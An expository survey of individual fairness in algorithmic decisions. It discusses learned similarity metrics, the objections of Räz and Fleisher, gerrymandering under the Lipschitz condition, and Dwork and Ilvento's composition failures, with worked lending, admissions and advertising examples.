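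The researchers used three existing methods to learn Mahalanobis distances from 140 defendants, then tested them on the other 60. The learned distances reproduced comparisons between ratings much better than Euclidean distance, but were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants. In a separate test on scores from the COMPAS risk tool, the better version of one method got 29% to 38% of comparisons wrong, against 31% to 40% for Euclidean distance. The researchers call this a large margin, but the differences were 2 to 5 percentage points and the reported uncertainty was 3 to 6 points.

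Participants' bail decisions varied widely even for defendants they placed at the same level of risk. On average, participants granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%. For defendants they considered likely to reoffend, the rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%. Agreeing on which defendants are similar would not settle this disagreement, because lenient and strict predictors can both comply with the same similarity metric.

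### When judges disagree or share a bias

Ilvento assumes one arbiter, or several who agree on everything, and leaves differences between arbiters to later work. The Bradley–Terry model allows for different answers but treats them as random errors around a single true distance. Suppose that half the judges care only about applicants' incomes and half only about their neighbourhoods. When asked whether j or k is more like i, judges in the first half choose k with probability 88%, and judges in the second half choose k with probability 12%. The pooled answers are evenly split, so for this question the model treats j and k as equally far from i, though none of the judges believes this. Collecting more answers makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

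One could instead learn a separate distance for each judge and combine them by an explicit rule. Using the smallest distance for each pair forbids any difference in treatment that at least one judge would forbid, while using the largest forbids only those that every judge would forbid. The second rule is close to the aim of Mukherjee and colleagues, who assume that people mostly agree about fairness in many applications and want to correct at least the biases that people agree on.

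Neither rule is neutral. Suppose two judges disagree about applicants E, F and G in the same way as the two causal models of marriage. The smallest-distance rule again requires all three to have the same score. The largest-distance rule puts every pair 0.8 apart, so it no longer guarantees E the same score as anyone, although each judge thinks E should have the same score as one of the other two applicants.

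A bias that all the judges share is harder to detect because it causes no disagreement. If every judge considers people from poor neighbourhoods less like reliable borrowers, their answers will be consistent and the learned distance will include the prejudice. A predictor can then pass every fairness test that uses that distance. Ilvento's assumption that the arbiter has no explicit biases does not rule out biases that the arbiter is unaware of. Hiding sensitive attributes from the judges, which Wang and colleagues did not do, would help only partly, since judges can also recognise proxies for them.

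A regulator could recruit separate panels, for example one of lenders and one of rejected applicants, and compare the distances learned from each. Large differences would show where one panel's shared assumptions affect the result, though not which panel is right. The comparison would miss any prejudice common to both panels.

Publishing the distance, as Dwork and colleagues propose, lets outsiders object to it, but only if they can understand it. People can argue about a weight of 0.5 on a neighbourhood index, but they can hardly argue about a matrix applied to hundreds of numbers from inside a neural network. For a learned distance, a regulator would also need to publish the questions, the judges' answers, and how it chose the judges.

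## Objections: does the metric capture fairness or assume it?

A predictor could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still be unfair, even if a regulator had published the distance and everyone understood and accepted it. Critics also doubt that a good distance exists for every task. A better metric would resolve some of their objections, but others apply under every metric and therefore count against the definition itself.

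### Metrics that permit almost anything

Räz shows that one choice of features and metric makes the condition empty:

1. With enough recorded detail, such as photographs or DNA sequences, no two people have the same features.
2. The "discrete" metric puts any two people with different features at distance 1.
3. Acceptance probabilities never differ by more than 1.
4. With these features and this metric, every predictor therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

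If the metric treats every pair of applicants as very different, a lender could refuse everyone born on a Tuesday and still satisfy the fairness condition. At the other extreme, if the lender records only whether applicants have a bank account, everyone with an account must get the same prediction, however different their finances.

Räz points out that the important question is how much weight a metric puts on individual details. Nobody would propose the discrete metric for lending, but ordinary Euclidean distance can have a similar effect. With k standardised features, the root-mean-square distance between two random applicants is √(2k), which is 2 for two features and 20 for 200. If L is 0.1, the chances of two applicants at that distance may differ by up to 0.2 with two features and up to 2 with 200. The second limit has no effect, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. A lender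 could therefore loosen the condition just by collecting more data.

Räz also considers a distance based only on outcomes. Two people must then get the same prediction if they have exactly the same chance of, for example, repaying a loan. Detailed features usually give nearly everyone a slightly different chance, so the rule seldom applies. An applicant with an 81.2% chance of repaying and one with 81.3% could get opposite predictions.

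Räz uses the same point against Binns, who holds that individual fairness contradicts the legal ideal of judging each person's case individually. Räz replies that if everyone's features are unique, the condition allows a separate decision for each person, but it also allows arbitrary decisions.

These objections apply to particular metrics and feature spaces. Dwork and colleagues can answer that a metric must be public, and that a regulator would reject one that puts all applicants at distance 1. The protection then comes from whoever reviews the metric and the list of features, because the inequality allows bad choices of either.

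### Unfair predictors under an agreed metric

The Lipschitz condition limits how steeply predictions may change, but the lender still decides where they rise, stay level or fall. Räz proves that a lender can use this freedom against a group whose members are concentrated in one range of scores, and he calls this gerrymandering.

Suppose a lender serves two equally large towns, North and South. Everyone agrees that the distance between two applicants is the difference in their creditworthiness, which is scored from 0 to 1. South's applicants are split evenly between scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and North's between 0.4 and 0.9, so both towns average 0.65. The lender first accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their creditworthiness, which satisfies the condition with L = 1.

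It then considers two new rules:

- **Flattening.** Everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 gets the same chance, and everyone above 0.6 moves down by 0.2 to avoid a jump. The lender then adds 0.15 to every chance, so that it expects to make as many loans as before.
- **Folding.** Chances fall instead of rising between 0.4 and 0.6, and everyone above 0.6 moves down by 0.4. The lender then adds 0.3 to every chance.

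| Town | Creditworthiness | Original chance | After flattening | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| South | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| North | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| North | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| South's average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| North's average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Both new rules are individually fair, because any two applicants' chances differ by no more than the distance between them. Yet the rules create a gap in average chances between two towns that are equally creditworthy on average. Folding produces a gap of 0.2, the largest possible here under the earthmover theorem. If both towns had the same distribution of creditworthiness, no individually fair rule could create a gap.

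A lender may not intend any of this. Räz thinks flattening could easily happen when a developer rescales scores or sorts people into risk bands.

One remedy is to require that a more creditworthy applicant never has a lower chance. This rules out folding but not flattening. A group condition such as Eva's base rate tracking would detect both. If creditworthiness is the true probability of repaying, both towns have a base rate of 65%, so base rate tracking requires their average chances to be equal.

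Another remedy is to require different treatment for different people. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) describes comparative justice as two principles, that similar cases should be treated similarly and dissimilar cases differently, and notes that individual fairness enforces only the first. Eva writes the second as an "inverse Lipschitz condition",

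D(Mx, My) ≥ d(x, y) for every x and y,

and finds it at least as compelling as the original.

Enforcing both conditions requires the difference between any two people's scores to equal the distance between them, which is usually impossible when each person gets a single score. In the earlier lending example, applicants B and C are each at Euclidean distance 1 from A and 1.41 from each other. If B's and C's scores each differ from A's by exactly 1, they differ from each other by 0 or 2, not 1.41. Even where both conditions can hold, as with the two towns, a lender could satisfy them after reversing the order of everyone's scores, because they constrain only the size of each difference, not who scores higher.

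Gerrymandering is possible under any metric that leaves a distance between the groups' distributions, so this objection applies to the definition of individual fairness. A better metric helps only if it reduces that distance.

### Treating everyone equally badly

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher 2021) raises four objections. The first is that fairness cannot be defined as the similar treatment of similar people, because some systems satisfy this principle and are still unfair.

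Fleisher gives examples of unfair systems that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. In one, a university rejects every applicant. In another, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending satisfies the condition, and its developers then add the same large amount to everyone's score. The differences between defendants stay the same, so the condition still holds, but every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason. Any arbitrary change that harms everyone equally produces a similar example, whatever the metric, so the objection applies to the definition itself.

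One can reply that the defendants have been wronged but not treated unfairly. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish comparative justice, which concerns how people are treated relative to one another, from non-comparative justice, which concerns whether a person gets what they are due. They count only comparative complaints as matters of fairness. The defendants' complaint is non-comparative, so on their view a measure of fairness need not detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds of complaint and puts little weight on whether both should be called "fairness". A court would have to correct the scores whether or not the complaint is called one of fairness.

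The reply does not help with the flattened rule. Applicants from South at 0.6 can compare themselves with other people and complain that they have the same chance as applicants from North at 0.4.

Changing every score by the same amount can still affect groups unequally once someone applies a cut-off. If the lender uses the original scores and accepts everyone above 0.55, it accepts all of South's applicants and half of North's. If it then lowers every score by 0.2 and keeps the cut-off, it accepts nobody from South and still accepts half of North's. Räz notes that this manipulation requires control over both the scores and the cut-off. The scores satisfy the condition before and after the change, but the yes-or-no decisions violate it both times.

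### Moral judgements that come before the metric

Fleisher's deepest objection is that individual fairness presupposes what it claims to define:

1. Building a similarity metric requires deciding which differences between people are relevant to the task.
2. That decision is itself a judgement about what is fair.
3. A definition that depends on earlier judgements about fairness is circular, and offers little guidance to anyone who has not made them.
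4. Individual fairness therefore cannot define fairness, and offers little guidance by itself.

Fleisher gives the example of two universities that want students who will succeed. Each trains an admissions system on its past decisions. The first university's decisions favoured white applicants, and its system predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds Black students back. The second university added points to Black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants had less access to preparation. (The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, after Fleisher wrote.) Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account, so only a moral judgement can show that one use of race is worse than the other.

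The second university's metric might put a white applicant with a score of 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. If a difference of 150 points matters between two white applicants, then by the triangle inequality the metric must put that Black applicant far from a white applicant with 1250, even though their scores are equal. Sensitive Subspace Robustness assumes the opposite, that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute should get the same result. Fleisher objects that the method therefore cannot count affirmative action as fair.

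Mathematics cannot determine who should count as similar. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* says that translating similarity into a distance is ill-posed without further context.

Defenders can accept that the definition is circular and still argue that it is useful. A metric makes moral judgements public. It can also, as Fleisher notes, gather many of them in one place, so that the Lipschitz condition can be used to identify violations. And it can extend them to new cases. If a panel puts x and y at distance 0.1, and y and z at distance 0.1, then the chances given to x and z may differ by at most 0.2, even if nobody on the panel compared them. So the third premise is right that the definition is circular, but it overstates the lack of guidance.

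Räz agrees that making moral choices explicit has merit, but sees no reason why they must be expressed as distances. A lender could instead publish a list of legitimate reasons for refusal, or a rule about who must never rank below whom. A distance also limits how differently two people can be treated, but it is harder to read than a list.

#### Getting the metric from judges or algorithms

The moral judgements can come from people who are asked to judge similarity, but if those people share a prejudice, the metric can reproduce it. Fleisher bases this objection on psychological research, which has found many biases that people share without knowing it.

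Fleisher grants that moral philosophy also relies on intuitions that may be biased. Philosophers check their intuitions against principles and theories and revise whichever seems less secure, a method known as reflective equilibrium. A panel could do the same, and could also compare results between groups, which may reveal a bias that no single comparison shows. The objection applies only to metrics learned from people and gives no reason to reject the definition.

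Dwork and colleagues suggested that machine learning could partly automate building a metric, so Eva considers replacing the judges with an algorithm. The algorithm might find the features that best predict repayment and weight each by its predictive power. But this algorithm may also be unfair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition requires another metric, which requires another algorithm, and so on. If one can use a different test to check that the algorithm is fair, one might as well use that test on the lender's predictor.

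Eva also points out that several models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. One model might use income and savings, and another might use job history and past rent payments. Two applicants could be close on the first set of features and far apart on the second, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either set.

The regress ends if people assess the resulting metric directly, as Yeom and Fredrikson propose for minimal metrics. But then the metric again depends on a moral judgement that people made without using it.

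### Values without a common scale

Fleisher also objects that some tasks have no accurate metric. A metric has to combine everything relevant into one number. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common measure applies to both. Fleisher argues that if a task involves such values, any single number will misrepresent them.

In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire. They have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on a test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee wants to promote intellectual achievement, community and diversity, and can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still can't decide, although it would clearly prefer Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300. If the two applicants had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points would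 have made the committee prefer Claire.

Fleisher infers that Bridget is at almost no distance from Claire with either score, while the two versions of Claire are further apart. If the first two distances are each 0.01 and the third is 0.05, they violate the triangle inequality, because the first two add up to only 0.02. Dropping the triangle inequality doesn't solve the problem, because each version of Claire must have a chance within 0.01 of Bridget's, so their chances cannot differ by more than 0.02.

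The doubtful step is inferring that two applicants are similar because the committee can't choose between them. Bridget and Claire are quite different applicants, so the committee could put Bridget at distance 0.5 from both versions of Claire, and the three distances would satisfy the triangle inequality. But the fairness condition would then be weak, since the committee could give Claire a 90% chance and Bridget 40%.

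Suppose instead that the committee thinks fairness requires giving Bridget the same chance as Claire, whether or not Claire has the extra points. Then Claire must have the same chance with the points as without them, whatever metric is used and even if none is used. The difficulty comes from expressing the treatment as a number, so it affects any rule that gives each person one score.

Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of who is similar to whom, but concedes that the ranking would restrict predictors less and would have to treat all three applicants as tied. If the objection succeeds, it rules out individual fairness for tasks with several competing goals, but not for tasks with a single goal, such as predicting whether someone will repay.

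### Fair decisions that combine into unfair ones

The objections so far concern one predictor at a time, but people usually face several. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that decisions that are fair one at a time can be unfair when combined. Their argument, in the case of advertising, is as follows:

1. A web page has one advertising slot, and two advertisers compete for it.
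2. Each advertiser bids fairly under the metric for its own product.
3. The chance of seeing one advert depends on how often the other advertiser takes the slot.
4. Two people may therefore be identical for the first advert and still have different chances of seeing it, because they differ for the second.

Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for the job advert is 0. The employer bids for each with probability 0.8. One visitor has just had a baby, and a seller of household goods bids for the new parent with probability 0.7 and for the other visitor with probability 0.1. Their distance for household goods is 0.6, so these bids are fair too. If the seller always outbids the employer, the chances of seeing the job advert are

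new parent: (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24,
other visitor: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

The chances differ by 0.48, but the distance allows no difference. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee about later processing does not apply, because the seller has information about the visitors beyond the employer's decision.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that such a failure is possible for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any rule for settling competing bids. They also cite a field study by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which an advert meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed heavily for some audiences.

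They propose a simple repair. The website first picks one advertiser at random and then applies only that advertiser's rule. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both visitors see the job advert with probability 0.4. Their chances of seeing the advert for household goods are 0.35 and 0.05, which is also within the limit. The repair leaves more slots empty, since the new parent now sees an advert 75% of the time instead of 94%, and the other visitor 45% instead of 82%.

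Fair decisions can also combine unfairly when they all concern the same task. Suppose two students have qualifications of 0.1 and 0.2, and every college admits each student with a probability equal to their qualification. Each college is fair because the students' chances differ by 0.1, the same as their qualifications. If both students apply to the same five colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 41% and 67%, a difference of 26 points. With 30 colleges, the difference shrinks to 4 points. Adding a fair college can't make a fair system unfair if every student has at least an even chance of getting into one of the existing colleges and at least an even chance at the new one.

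A regulator who audited each college or advertiser separately would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing individual components does not reliably show whether the whole system is fair or unfair. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) points to a related problem with rankings, where one person's result depends on everyone else's.

This objection applies to the definition when it covers one decision at a time. One can extend the inequality to the final result, such as admission to at least one college, but someone must then decide which result matters and who is responsible for it.

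Replacing individual fairness with a group condition would not avoid the problem. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, an employer finds that its job advert reaches too few women, so it bids more for women in general. A rival seller still outbids it for new mothers, and the extra adverts go to other women. Men and women can then see the job advert at equal rates while new mothers still miss out. The employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

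### Similar treatment as one source of evidence

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness should be one tool among many, used alongside group conditions. This concession answers the objection that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness, and it reduces the harm from gerrymandering and biased judges. The objection about incommensurable values remains, as does the question of what to do when individual and group conditions require different predictions.

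Comparative justice is a reason to keep similar treatment among these tools. A rejected applicant who can point to a similar applicant the lender accepted can demand an explanation without having to establish what either deserved.

This defence also depends on the metric. *Proceed with Caution* accepts the "Like Cases Maxim", that people with morally equivalent features should receive the same treatment, as a necessary condition of just procedures. It argues that algorithms fail this condition when they do not adequately model how structural injustice affects people differently. Two applicants with the same savings may not be alike if one had to overcome discrimination to save the money. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that measures of similarity may reflect past privilege, and calls for scrutinising them and also checking fairness between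 groups.

Treating similar people similarly may not be necessary for fairness. Johnson and Jordan, whom Fleisher cites, object that a distance-based version of this maxim forbids sharp age limits. A teenager is almost equally mature the day before and the day after reaching the driving age, but may drive only after reaching it. A metric could place people on either side of the limit far apart, but it would then only restate the law. A better defence of age limits is that nearly everyone reaches the required age, so the limits treat people alike over a lifetime. This defence does not apply to lenders' cut-offs, because many people never reach them.

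Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* proposes treating statistical fairness criteria as evidence of fairness rather than as necessary or sufficient conditions for it. Passing is then stronger evidence when an unfair predictor would be less likely to pass. Under the discrete metric, if no two people share the same features, every predictor passes, so passing is no evidence of fairness. Passing is stronger evidence under a demanding metric that the lender did not choose.

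Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that even good evidence about an algorithm reveals much about people's lives, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to real outcomes. On this view, researchers have to study the organisation that uses the algorithm. For example, a bank may give two similar applicants the same score, and a loan officer may then approve only one of them.

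A violation is also evidence of unfairness that can be rebutted. In Fleisher's example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one family is richer. The metric puts them at distance 0.01, yet the system scores them 0.9 and 0.7. The college could defend the difference by showing that the metric leaves out something relevant, such as the courses they took. If family wealth is the only explanation it can find, the poorer applicant has a good case that the scores are unfair.
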